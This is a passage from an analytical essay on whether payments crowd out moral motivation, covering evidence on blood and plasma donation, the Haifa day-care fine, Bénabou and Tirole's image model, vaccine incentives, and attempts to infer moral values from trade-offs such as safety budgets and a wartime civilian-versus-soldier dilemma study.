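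The exception was a free cholesterol test, which made no difference. Macis noted in a World Bank blog post about the review that donors in earlier surveys had named such tests among the rewards they would like most. A model fitted to those survey answers would have wrongly predicted that the test would work.

Macis gave several reasons why earlier studies were less favourable to payment. Many relied on hypothetical questions. Participants in experiments like the Swedish one knew that researchers were watching, while donors at most of the drives did not know they were part of a study. The earlier studies also tended to offer cash, whereas the drives offered things like T-shirts and gift cards, usually just for turning up. The Swedish experiment and the Red Cross drives differ in all these ways, and in the act itself, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

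*A fair exchange* cites a systematic review by Niza and colleagues which, unlike the review in *Science*, found that incentives had no effect on the likelihood of donating. The Niza review drew on limited evidence, and some of the incentives it covered were not financial. The Red Cross studies deserve more weight on this point because they are very large and count real donations, but they mostly concern small rewards in one country.

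### Whether a gift card is a payment

Blood services treat gift cards differently from cash, although to an economist a card for a shop that someone already uses is nearly as good. AABB (2025), an association of blood banks and transfusion specialists, defines voluntary donation as giving without cash or anything "that could substitute for money". It describes the gift cards, raffles and loyalty programmes common in the United States as small tokens compatible with that principle, yet a $15 gift card seems to be a substitute for money.

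Donors may nevertheless see a difference. Lacetera and Macis (2009), in *Do All Material Incentives for Prosocial Activities Backfire?*, surveyed 467 blood donors in an Italian town. They asked some how often they would donate if every donor received €10 each time, and asked the others about a €10 voucher for books or food. Most expected to donate as often as before, but 12.9% said they would stop if they received cash, compared with 3.5% for the voucher. With cash, 20.8% of women said they would donate less often or stop, compared with 10.9% of men. This makes the difference between the sexes in Sweden seem less likely to be due to chance.

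Nobody handed out any money, so the survey shows what donors think of cash, not how many would actually leave. Donors can say "I would stop" without giving anything up, and saying it shows the blood service that they aren't donating for the money. The cholesterol test is a reason not to take such answers literally. Still, the donors read almost identical questions about the same sum, so the form of the reward must have affected their answers. The success of gift cards is therefore weak evidence about the effects of cash, the reward Titmuss objected to.

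### Paid plasma and unpaid blood

Plasma donors in the United States receive substantial sums. Manufacturers turn plasma, the liquid part of blood, into medicines for immune and bleeding disorders. The website Parent's Guide to Cord Blood reports an average payment of $70 per donation, and the rules allow two donations a week. According to Ockenfels and Roth, the United States supplies about 70% of the world's plasma. Few people doubt that payment brings in plasma. The disagreement is about whether payment reduces unpaid blood donation, an effect close to what Titmuss predicted.

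Several blood organisations expect payment to draw donors away from unpaid donation. Peter Jaworski's *Blood Feud* collects some of their statements. In 2016 the European Blood Alliance said that unpaid services in countries with both paid and unpaid systems had growing difficulty finding and keeping donors. In 2019 a senior American Red Cross executive warned of the "potential cannibalization" of volunteer donations.

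Jaworski and English (2020), in *The Introduction of Paid Plasma in Canada and the U.S.*, tested the prediction with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in blood donation where paid plasma centres opened with the change elsewhere. In the three Canadian cities where centres opened in 2016 and 2017, they found 80 to 100 extra blood donations for every 1,000 plasma donations. In a larger set of 39 American cities, the gain was only 8 to 16 per 1,000.

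The two estimates differ roughly tenfold, and *Is Paid Plasma Crowding Out Voluntary Blood Donations?*, a summary of the Canadian research, notes that the effects vary from city to city, so there is little reason to expect a similar gain elsewhere. The method also assumes that, without the new centres, blood donation would have followed the same trend in both groups of cities. If plasma companies choose growing cities, or if blood services recruit harder when a rival opens, the analysis could miss a loss of donors, though probably not a collapse in unpaid donation as large as New York's in the 1960s.

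Jaworski suspects that plasma centres make people more aware of donation in general. Most of his students who had never given blood said nobody had asked them to. If he is right, the extra donations come from publicity, not from payment strengthening people's moral motives.

In *The blood feud*, a review of the debate, Jaworski (2025) reports that plasma donations in Germany rose by 12.7% between 2022 and 2023. Blood donations also rose, by 2.6%, though they might have grown faster without paid plasma. The review favours payment, and Jaworski discloses consulting fees from the plasma company CSL Behring and travel support from another, Grifols.

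A study in the Czech city of Brno is more informative because it followed individual donors. After a commercial plasma centre opened, more donors at first moved from the public blood service to the centre than the other way, but by 2012 the flow had reversed. The researchers found that money and curiosity drew students and other young donors to the centre. Once they had steady jobs, these donors preferred the public service, partly because it offered them a tax benefit. Moving from paid plasma to "unpaid" blood was therefore not necessarily a move towards altruism, since some donors were exchanging one reward for another that suited them better.

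Hungary is an even less clear case. When Canadian Blood Services asked collectors in Germany, Austria, Hungary and Czechia whether commercial plasma had reduced blood donation, they said that overall it had not. But the European Blood Alliance says that Hungary introduced a law requiring paid plasma donors to give blood as well. Steady blood collection under such a law is poor evidence that people are still willing to volunteer.

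Countries can also collect more plasma without paying donors. *Voluntary non-remunerated plasma collection in Denmark* reports that unpaid plasma donations in Denmark rose by 167% between 2016 and 2025, after the country expanded its collection capacity, but they still cover only 65% of its needs.

In August 2026, Grifols paused its paid plasma collection in Canada. Two people who had given plasma at its Winnipeg clinics had died in the preceding months, and The Canadian Press' *Scrutinized private clinic pauses plasma collection across Canada* (2026) reports that government inspectors had found several breaches of the rules. Friends of Medicare's *Paid Plasma Ban Urgently Needed*, a campaign page, has since said that centres in Alberta are set to reopen. Researchers would struggle to use this pause to test whether blood donation changes when payment for plasma stops, because news of the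 deaths could also have frightened people away from giving blood.

### What happened to the motives

A rise in donations shows that the total effect of a reward was positive, but donors may still have lost some of their goodwill, like the passer-by with the sofa. Larger cards drew more donations, but that doesn't rule out such a loss. Suppose a donor's goodwill is worth $20 to her, and the presence of a reward reduces it by $5. Cards worth $5, $10 and $15 would then make her willing to bear $20, $25 and $30 of trouble. Without the loss, the figures would be $25, $30 and $35. Donations rise with the value of the card in both cases.

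The smallest card is a better test, because in this example it only just makes up for the lost goodwill. In the Red Cross experiment, even the $5 card increased donations. If people valued it at about $5, any loss of goodwill among those close to donating was typically worth less than that. By the same reasoning, the loss among the Swedish women was worth more than 50 kronor. The American results therefore rule out large losses of motive, though not small ones, at least for gift cards.

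If rewards permanently damage the motive to give, donations should stay below their old level after the rewards end. Lacetera and colleagues saw a drop immediately after their gift-card offer ended, but they attributed it to donors who had given early to get a card and then had to wait some weeks before giving again. *Rewarding Volunteers* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim 2014), the published version of the study, reported no long-term effects. In Haifa, by contrast, parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed.

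In Italy, employees who give blood are entitled to a paid day off. Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that donors kept giving more often even after they stopped being eligible for it. This could be crowding in, if years of donating had made them care more about it, but it could equally be habit, since someone who has gone to the same clinic every few months for a decade may hardly think about why she goes.

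These results make lasting damage to most donors' moral motives unlikely. They can't rule out that the motive weakens only while a reward is on offer, because donations would still return to normal once it ended. A minority could also have left in disgust without changing the averages, if the reward attracted enough others to replace them.

The best evidence of a weakened motive comes from the gift-card experiment itself. According to the 2011 version, some people received a reward by surprise, so it can't have drawn them in. Afterwards they were less likely to donate than people who had received nothing. Lacetera and colleagues suggested that the surprise had harmed some donors' intrinsic motivation. But some donors may also have started waiting for drives that offered a card, even if they cared about patients as much as before. To separate these explanations, researchers could hand out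 surprise cards with a clear statement that the Red Cross would never offer them again. Donors would then have nothing to wait for, so a fall in donations would be much harder to explain without a loss of motive.

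## Why payment sometimes backfires

Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the day-care centres dropped their fine, whereas American blood donors showed no lasting change once their gift cards stopped. An explanation of why payment backfires must be consistent with both results. A payment may give people new information, change what the act means to them, or make a good deed weaker evidence of good character. These explanations lead to different predictions and have different implications for inferring people's values from their behaviour.

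### A fine as information

Gneezy and Rustichini modelled the information explanation as a game between the owner of a day-care centre and the parents. The contract did not mention any consequence of lateness, so parents had to guess. In the game, a severe owner can expel a child, while a mild owner can at most charge a fine. Parents think both kinds of owner are equally likely.

Imagine a father who values an extra half hour at 15 shekels and would lose 5,000 shekels if the centre expelled his child. He knows how much lateness the owner has put up with so far. If he goes beyond that, he runs a 50% risk of expulsion, so he holds back. Then the owner announces a fine of 10 shekels. A severe owner would have expelled someone instead, so he concludes that she is mild. He can now pay 10 shekels for something worth 15 to him, and he comes late whenever it suits him. If she withdraws the fine,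 he still knows that she is mild.

The game therefore predicts little lateness at first, more under the fine and no improvement afterwards, as in Haifa, without assuming that parents feel any guilt. It also fits the slow rise over the first few weeks, when parents could have been testing how the owners would react. A sensible owner in this game would never introduce a fine while parents kept to the tolerated level, because doing so would reveal her weakness. The parents in Haifa didn't know that the researchers had introduced the fine.

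The scheme in Asnières also fits this explanation. The town warned that it could exclude the children of persistently late parents, so parents had no reason to think the charge was the worst that could happen, and lateness fell. But the charges were also much higher than in Haifa, which alone could explain the fall.

Gneezy and Rustichini mention another possible explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. Once one parent is late, the teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent adds almost nothing to her burden. If the fine led a few more parents to come late, others may have felt free to come late too, and parents could have kept doing so after the fine ended.

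### Help that becomes a commodity

"A Fine Is a Price" offers an alternative explanation based on social norms. People feel they should accept free help sparingly, but they feel comfortable buying as much of a service as they like. The fine put a price on the teacher's extra time, so parents could buy more of it without feeling guilty.

This explains why lateness increased, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended. Without the fine, the teacher was doing parents a favour again, so we would expect them to go back to being careful. Gneezy and Rustichini added another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", under which parents treated the teacher's time as a product that was now free. They admitted that they needed three norms to explain three facts, and said that the real test would be independent evidence that people follow these norms.

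A fine can also change the meaning of an act for the better. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe an experiment in which Juan Camilo Cárdenas asked Colombian villagers how much they would take from a shared resource. Without a fine, they took 44% less than a purely selfish person would have taken. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than a selfish person facing the same fine would have. Raising the fine had almost no further effect. Cárdenas thought the fine had worked as a reminder that the resource belonged to everyone, which would be crowding in. The letter to parents in Asnières, unlike the notice in Haifa, contained a similar moral reminder.

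### A good deed that proves less

The most influential formal model is that of Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*. It starts from image concern, the wish to look moral to others or to oneself. People differ in how public-spirited they are and in how much they care about money, and observers have to infer both from what they do. Each person chooses how much of a good deed to do so as to maximise

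utility = (va + vy·y)·a − C(a) + μa·E(va | a, y) − μy·E(vy | a, y)

If the good deed is volunteering, the terms mean the following:

- *a* is the number of hours she volunteers, and *va* is what each hour of helping is worth to her for its own sake.
- *y* is the payment per hour and *vy* is how much she cares about money, so *vy·y* is what the payment for an hour is worth to her.
- *C(a)* is the cost to her in time and trouble.
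- *E(va | a, y)* is how public-spirited observers would expect someone to be who volunteers *a* hours at payment *y*. The weight *μa* combines how much she cares about this impression with how visible her volunteering is.
- *E(vy | a, y)* is how fond of money they would expect her to be, and *μy* is the weight she gives to that. The minus sign is there because people don't want to look greedy.

The observers can include her own future self. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge their own character partly by their past actions. If so, payment can make a good deed weaker evidence of her character, even if nobody else knows she was paid.

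With one set of values that Bénabou and Tirole used to plot their model, a low payment can do harm while a high one works. The average volunteer's public spirit (*va*) is 4 and her love of money (*vy*) is 1. She gives a weight of 14.6 to looking public-spirited and doesn't mind looking greedy. Public spirit varies five times as much between people as love of money does. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that the trouble of each hour equals its number, so the tenth hour is 10 units of trouble and the twentieth is 20. She volunteers until the trouble of another hour equals its benefit to her.

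Without payment, only greater public spirit can explain why some people volunteer more than others, so an extra hour brings a volunteer the full image value of 14.6. With payment, they may also do so because they like money more. At y dollars an hour, the model multiplies the image value by 1/(1 + y²/25), the share of the differences in hours that observers attribute to public spirit. This share is a half at $5 an hour and a tenth at $15. The average volunteer therefore does 4 + 14.6 = 18.6 hours without payment, 4 + 5 + 7.3 = 16.3 hours at $5 and 4 + 15 + 1.5 = 20.5 hours at $15.

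Two examples show how this affects observers' judgments. Anna is more public-spirited than average and cares less about money (*va* = 6, *vy* = 0.6). Bea is less public-spirited than average and cares more about money (*va* = 2, *vy* = 1.4).

| Payment per hour | Image value of an extra hour | Average hours | Anna's hours | Bea's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6 | 18.6 | 20.6 | 16.6 |
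| $5 | 7.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| $15 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 24.5 |

At $5, the two women volunteer the same number of hours, so nobody can tell from their hours which of them cares more about the cause. The charity would have to pay nearly $13 an hour to get as many hours as it did for free.

In this example, a payment of $1 slightly raises the average, to 19.0 hours. The model can explain why tiny payments backfire only if it also assumes that people mind looking greedy. Unpaid hours reveal nothing about greed, but once the work is paid, working more looks like wanting the money. Bénabou and Tirole show that the drop can be very steep if people differ much more in their love of money than in their feelings about the task.

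They add that outside the laboratory, payment should start to backfire when it exceeds the value of a person's time, not as soon as it exceeds zero. A donor who gives up an hour for a $5 gift card has probably given up more than she received, so she hardly looks greedy. This may be one reason small gift cards did no visible harm to blood donation.

### Where the explanations disagree

Some of the predictions below come directly from the two papers, and the rest follow from their reasoning.

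| | Information | Changed meaning | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people can see the payment | Makes little difference | Makes little difference, since people can feel guilty in private | Payment does more harm |
| Size of the payment | Depends on what the sum reveals, and a large enough fine still deters | Any payment changes the meaning, and after that more money has its usual effect | Low payments can do harm and high ones outweigh it |
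| The payment ends | People remember what they learned, so behaviour doesn't recover | Behaviour doesn't recover if a commodity stays a commodity | Behaviour recovers, because the act is a clear sign of character again |
| The act also benefits the person doing it | Payment can still backfire, for instance by suggesting danger | Little harm if people already see the act as self-interested | Little harm, because the act was never a clear sign of character |
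| What changes | Beliefs | The norm that people apply | What the act says about a person |

There are many other models. Bruers (2024), in *Review of behavioral economics models of the altruistic crowding‐out effect*, counts 13 and sorts them into five types. In all of them people maximise their expected utility, so if people do fewer good deeds when paid, that doesn't show they are irrational. It also doesn't show which model is right, because all 13 can produce this drop.

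Bowles and Polanía-Reyes list a dislike of being controlled as one possible reason that payment backfires. They cite an experiment in which children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object. After receiving toys as rewards, the children helped 40% less often. Children that young probably weren't worried about looking greedy and probably had no views on what should be for sale. An incentive can also reveal what an employer thinks of the staff. When the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, firefighters' sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 over a year. Many were apparently angry, though the commissioner had also cancelled their holiday bonuses in the meantime.

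### Small payments

The idea that tiny payments are worse than none comes largely from *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), which reports the IQ-question experiment in full. Each group had 40 students. Those who heard nothing about extra pay averaged 28.4 correct answers out of 50, compared with 23.1 for those promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, 34.7 for one shekel and 34.1 for three.

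The evidence for the well-known drop from 28.4 to 23.1 is fairly weak (p = 0.09). Most of the drop came from students who barely tried. Eleven of the 40 students promised a tenth of a shekel scored below 16, compared with six of the 40 who heard nothing about extra pay. Without these low scorers, the students promised payment average 30.7 and the others 33.1, and the difference is not statistically significant. So the small payment seems to have made a few more people give up, while the rest worked nearly as hard as before. This looks more like some students changing their view of the task than like the volunteering example, where the image value of an hour falls equally for everyone.

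Gneezy and Rustichini also ran a version with a moral purpose, in which pairs of teenagers went door to door collecting for charity. There were 30 pairs in each group. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1% of what they collected brought in 154, and those promised 10% brought in 219. The difference between no pay and 1% was again only suggestive (p = 0.10). Nine pairs in the 1% group collected nothing, compared with three in the unpaid group. But the ten best unpaid pairs also averaged more than the ten best pairs in the 1% group (439 shekels compared with 316), so giving up can't be the whole explanation.

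A larger retest makes this second result more credible. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024) assigned 245 pairs of high-school students to different incentives for collecting donations. Pairs promised 1% again collected less than pairs with no incentive. The students knew the researchers were paying, so they had no reason to think their reward would come out of the charity's money. The study did not repeat the IQ questions, so the evidence for that result is still thin.

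In the retest, Asulin and colleagues also told some pairs how important the task was and promised them public recognition. These pairs collected more than any others. In the 1998 version, all the pairs had heard about the importance of the cause and knew that their results would be public, so even the "unpaid" pairs had received this encouragement. The success of the pairs promised recognition supports the image explanation, but the message about importance could have worked by itself.

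People are poor at predicting these effects. Gneezy and Rustichini offered 53 other students one shekel for every question that a randomly matched test-taker got right. Each student could choose to give the test-taker a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, and 46 did, even though this payment made test-takers do worse. Like the British participants in the sofa study, these students saw the options side by side.

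The bonus experiment with German students, described earlier, gives a rough idea of how much harm comes from the presence of money and how much from its amount. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of a bonus removed 21% of the contributions that self-interest could not explain. They also estimate that each further unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31 units, instead of the 0.42 expected from selfish students. A change in the meaning of the choice would produce the initial loss, but the smaller increase per unit suggests that the amount matters too. Both estimates rely on a straight line through only two sizes of bonus.

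### Payment that others can see

Of the three explanations, only the image explanation gives visibility a central role. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (Graf, Merz and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people worked to earn money for a charity. Paying the participants as well made them work harder if nobody else could see the payment. If others could see it, they worked no harder than unpaid participants, or even less hard. Neither the information explanation nor the commodity explanation predicts this difference.

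Bénabou and Tirole thought the Swedish blood experiment also fitted their model, because women were less willing to become donors when offered cash, and their willingness recovered when they could give the cash to charity. This explanation works only if women care more than men about looking compassionate, which the experiment did not measure.

Publicity can also undermine its own effect. If people differ in how much they care about their image, a very visible good deed starts to look like showing off. In the model, once visibility is high, making good deeds eight times as visible only doubles the amount that concern for image adds to contributions.

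In the model, looking paid is always embarrassing, but this probably depends on where people live. Graf and colleagues replaced that assumption with survey data on how acceptable people in 28 European countries find rewards for giving blood. Where people approved of time off work as a reward, countries that offered it tended to have more donors. There was no such pattern for money. This comparison is only modest evidence that local norms affect whether a reward is embarrassing, because the countries differ in many other ways.

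*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined studies of people who contribute to open-source software, which volunteers and paid developers write together, and to similar online projects. On platforms that display points, ranks or badges, people who cared more about their reputation put in more effort (a correlation of 0.35). On platforms without such displays, the correlation was zero, though only three samples came from those platforms. This supports the assumption that image motivates people when others can see what they do, but it doesn't test whether payment weakens that motive.

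### When the payment ends

In Haifa, lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, and in the second day-care study it rose again. If the image explanation were right, lateness should have fallen, because punctuality would once more have been a sign of consideration. The information and commodity explanations both fit, and the counts can't distinguish between them. A centre could test them by introducing a small fine while stating that it would still expel children whose parents were often late. Such a fine should not increase lateness if parents had only been learning what the owner would tolerate, but it still might if they had come to see the teacher's time as something to buy.

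Lasting harm like that in Haifa seems to be unusual. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 people who live off natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conserving them. On average, payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people conserved no less than they would have if they had never been paid. Vorlaufer and colleagues warn that the experiments have methodological weaknesses and may not represent real conservation programmes, where payments can last for years. Opposite reactions in different groups can also cancel out in an average.

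One large experiment did find crowding out while an incentive was on offer. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, gave 2,058 people in rural Senegal real money, which they could keep or donate to a public good. Everyone played once with a private reward for donating and once without. The reward stopped growing once a donation reached a certain size, so it gave people no financial reason to change donations above that size. Yet people who gave more than that amount in the unrewarded game gave 13% less, on average, when there was a reward.

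The image explanation does not easily account for this drop, because someone who gives beyond the limit is plainly not doing it for the reward. The drop fits better with the idea that the reward changed what giving meant. The most generous participants cut back the most, much as the more caring participants did in Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup's laboratory test of fines.

However, the drop could be a statistical effect, since people who gave unusually much in one game will tend to give less in the other regardless of reward. Lancker and colleagues reply that this would happen whichever game came first, whereas the drop was especially large when the rewarded game came second. But if people also tend to give less in their second game, rewarded or not, the two tendencies would add up when the rewarded game came second and cancel out when it came first. That would produce the same pattern without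 any crowding out. Having some people play the unrewarded game twice would show how large these tendencies are.

Participants who played the rewarded game first showed no strong drop, and Lancker and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect mostly disappears once the reward is removed. The result could also mean that the reward did no harm when it came first, or that it did lasting harm and these people gave less in both games. Comparing unrewarded donations between people who had already seen the reward and people who hadn't would help distinguish these explanations.

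### Acts that also serve the person who does them

If payment does harm by obscuring a person's good character, it should do little harm to acts that never revealed much about character. *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2025) applies this reasoning to vaccination. People get vaccinated to protect themselves as well as others, so getting vaccinated doesn't prove kindness even when it is unpaid, and payment has no proof to obscure. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore predicted no crowding out, and found none in their experiment.

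Evidence from actual vaccinations is consistent with this. *Incentives to Vaccinate*, a field experiment with 5,324 people, found that a guaranteed $20 raised the vaccination rate by 13 percentage points in the short run and 9 in the long run. The payment did not make people less likely to get vaccinated in future.

*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 513 American adults who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccine. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without an incentive but declined when asked to consider a payment. Raising the subject of payment also lowered belief in the vaccine's safety by 9 percentage points. The information explanation would predict this, since people may wonder why anyone needs to pay them to take something safe.

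These results don't necessarily conflict. People who already distrust a vaccine have more reason than the general public to treat payment as a warning. The figure of one in seven also counts only those who turned against vaccination, so it isn't the net effect of payment. It is also based on stated willingness, while the field experiment recorded vaccinations.

Open-source contributors also have mixed motives, since the work can be enjoyable, useful and good for a career. Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that contributors who were paid, or who cared more about money, tended to enjoy the work slightly more (a correlation of 0.21 across 11 samples). If money generally destroyed enjoyment, the correlation should be negative. But companies may hire the volunteers who already like the work most, and a one-time survey can't show whether a developer enjoyed it more before being paid. Omidmand and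 Nosratabadi say researchers would have to follow the same people before and after pay starts to find out.

### Changed values or only changed behaviour

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use their own eating habits to explain the difference between a change of values and a change of situation. They live in Italy and eat far more pasta than they did in their home countries. They may have acquired a taste for it, or they may just be following local custom. What they eat after moving home would show which explanation is right. Similarly, a payment can bring out a different motive only while it is offered, or it can change the person's motives permanently.

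Behaviour after the payment ends is useful but inconclusive evidence of whether people's values have changed. A father who has learned that the day-care owner is lenient will keep arriving late, though he may respect the teacher as much as before. Payment can make people behave worse by giving them information, changing what an act means or affecting how they look to others, without changing what they care about.

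This makes it risky to infer values directly from behaviour. Anna's public spirit is the same in every row of the volunteering table, but an analyst who measured it by her hours would think a $5 payment had made her care less. At $15, he would wrongly think Bea was more public-spirited than Anna. Unpaid choices may not reflect moral motives alone either. The unpaid hours rank Anna and Bea correctly but greatly exaggerate how much both care. Anna volunteers 20.6 hours without pay, and 14.6 of those come from her wish to look good. She would volunteer 6 hours if neither she nor anyone else would ever draw conclusions from it.

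Asking people about their motives can also mislead. In the open-source studies, altruism correlated at 0.53 with people's stated intention to keep contributing but at only 0.21 with their effort. For money, both correlations were 0.25. The 0.53 figure depends partly on one dissertation with an unusually high result, and most samples measured only intention or only effort. Still, contributors may overstate their altruism, or they may be sincere but lack the time to act on it.

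A hypothetical offer can raise the same difficulties as a real one. A Swiss resident who accepted the repository without payment but refused it when offered 5,000 francs a year may have decided that the site was dangerous, stopped thinking of accepting it as a civic duty, or wanted to show the interviewer that she was not for sale. A model fitted to her answers would record the same refusal in each case. If she had decided that the site was dangerous, her sense of civic duty could be as strong as before, and better evidence about safety might be enough to change her answer.

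## The case for inferring moral values from trades

People who infer values from trades can admit that it is hard to know why a Swiss resident turned down a repository that came with 5,000 francs a year, and still defend the method. Hospitals, charities and governments can't afford every good thing, so whenever they pay for one they give up some amount of another. On this view, people who answer a survey about trades are stating openly the rates that their institutions already use implicitly.

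### Two safety budgets

Suppose a city spends $10 million on sprinklers for old offices, which should save one life. In the same year it turns down $10 million of pedestrian crossings, which should save five. Building the crossings instead would save four more lives for the same money.

If the city cares only about lives and money, we can write the value it puts on a life as *v* million dollars. Buying the sprinklers makes sense only if *v* is at least 10, and turning down the crossings only if *v* is at most 2, so no value fits both decisions. Suppose the city keeps moving money between projects until no swap would help. It will then fund the projects that cost less than some amount per life saved, and none that cost more. If the most expensive project it funds costs $6 million per life saved and the cheapest it rejects costs $8 million, it is acting as if a life were worth between $6 million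 and $8 million, even if no councillor would name a figure.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduces this kind of reasoning with the example of a hospital administrator who can pay for a five-year-old's liver transplant or spend the money on other things. The essay explains why it may make sense to think of an advanced AI as having a consistent order of preferences. Other researchers have since fitted exchange rates to language models' answers.

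Real safety measures differ in cost far more than the sprinklers and the crossings do. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 measures. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per year of life for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. In a summary for the think tank NCPA, Tengs reported that 185 of the measures cost the United States about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years of life.

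The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, objected that this research relies on "controversial moral judgments about whose life is worth saving". She also accused Tengs's co-author John Graham of misusing the data to claim that federal regulations kill 60,000 Americans a year. Another reason for caution is that some of the 185 measures had never been carried out, and a costly measure that a government never adopts doesn't show what the government is willing to pay.

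Some differences in cost may also be deliberate. A city might spend more to protect people from a factory's poison than from falling off their own ladders, because it thinks the factory is wronging them. A defender of the method can treat protection from wrongs as another good with its own rate. That is fair, but the analyst then has to know which goods people care about before she can infer any rates.

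A bigger problem is that the rate may depend on the budget rather than the spender's values. Suppose the official who runs the city's safety programme gets another $50 million. She funds the projects she had rejected at $8 million per life saved, and then some at $12 million. Her apparent value of a life has doubled, but her morals haven't changed. We can infer her values from the rate only if she also decides how much money to take from other uses.

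She may not have a rate. She could accept every swap that saves more lives for the same money and still have no opinion about how much money a life is worth. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the general claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility risks choosing something worse than another available option.

The implied-rate argument works better as advice to people allocating money than as a way to infer their values. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that it costs about $7,000 to prevent the death of one child under five with malaria nets. To compare this with a charity that achieves something else, GiveWell has to decide how much each outcome matters. It publishes these "moral weights", so anyone who disagrees can see what to dispute. Because GiveWell states its weights, the example shows why an allocator needs rates, but it doesn't show that an analyst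 can recover them from people's choices.

### Civilians and soldiers

An analyst can learn more about people's moral values from their trades if people already weigh moral goods against each other consistently. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they do, with 1,745 American adults recruited online. Participants read about a war that country A is certain to win. A can fight the enemy's army, or bomb civilians so that the enemy surrenders sooner and fewer soldiers die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A bombs nobody, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. In between, each civilian killed saves 1.5 soldiers. Participants chose the outcome they felt was morally right.

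Each person answered 21 versions of a basic story with different numbers, and the same 21 versions of a changed story. In the basic story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the changed story, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Some people saw the changed story first.

Most standard moral dilemmas allow only two extreme answers, but this one usually allowed compromises, and 71% of participants chose at least one. Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's answers contradicted one another, using a test from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. For example, suppose a woman can spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers, or spare 1 million civilians and save 4 million soldiers. She picks the first. In the next version, the first option saves 2.5 million soldiers and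 the second only 3.5 million. If she now picks the second, she has switched to an option that got worse and away from one that got better, which is a contradiction. The test also catches contradictions that involve longer chains of answers. The results for the basic story were:

| | Never contradicted themselves | Median number of contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose compromises | 59% | 0 |
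| Simulated people answering at random | about 0% | 61 |
| Simulated people copying a random participant's answer each time | about 0% | 45 |

The simulated people in the last row respond to the numbers just as the participants did on average, but they still contradict themselves often. So the participants' consistency can't come only from noticing when a civilian's death would save more soldiers.

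Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a formula to the average answers. Slightly rounded, it gives the rightness of an outcome in the basic story as

rightness = √(0.61·c) + √(0.39·s)

where *c* and *s* are the millions of civilians and soldiers who survive. In the version with 6 million soldiers, the formula is highest when about 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers survive. It also gives an exchange rate. If equal numbers of both survive, one more civilian is worth 1.25 more soldiers. The rate rises to about 2 if the soldiers volunteered and falls to about 1 if the civilians supported the war.

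This is strong evidence that people can make orderly moral trade-offs, but some of them may have followed a simple rule adopted for the survey, such as always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. Someone following that rule makes the same choices as someone who maximises *c* times *s*. Her answers would be consistent, apart from the effects of rounding to whole millions, and she wouldn't need to remember earlier ones. Guzmán and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, and when they rule out conscious reasoning because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons.

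Most participants did not always split the difference. Those who compromised did so in an average of 8.8 of the 15 versions that allowed it. But a participant could also pass the test by splitting the difference when each civilian's death saves few soldiers and saving all the soldiers when it saves many. That rule may reflect a real moral view, or it may just be a convenient way to get through 42 similar questions.

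The psychologist Joshua Greene has proposed that the thought of killing bystanders sets off an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against other values. In response to the study, he said that his theory doesn't rule out compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of his theory explains why the compromises were consistent. Simple rules like splitting the difference might explain that consistency.

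Guzmán and colleagues' theory also limits what an analyst can infer. They think the mind builds a set of weights for each situation and discards it afterwards. As evidence, 78% of participants changed some answers when the story changed, yet most stayed consistent within each story. If the theory is right, an analyst can't assume the rate of 1.25 will hold in another dilemma. But the changes made moral sense, since 69% of participants never assigned more deaths to a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing. A model that included consent could predict them, provided the analyst knew that consent mattered.

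Orderly choices don't have to come from a single ranking either. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a model in which a person has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Suppose someone puts fairness far above loyalty seven times out of ten and loyalty far above fairness the other three. A Bradley-Terry model would score fairness 0.85 points higher, which suggests a mild preference for fairness, even though she strongly prefers one value or the other on every occasion.

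The answers can still be informative. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* reports that direct choices between moral concerns help predict people's politics even after accounting for other measures. But *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* notes that real dilemmas rarely come with figures as clear as the war study's death tolls, so it is uncertain how far people make such trades outside a survey.

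### Paying kidney donors

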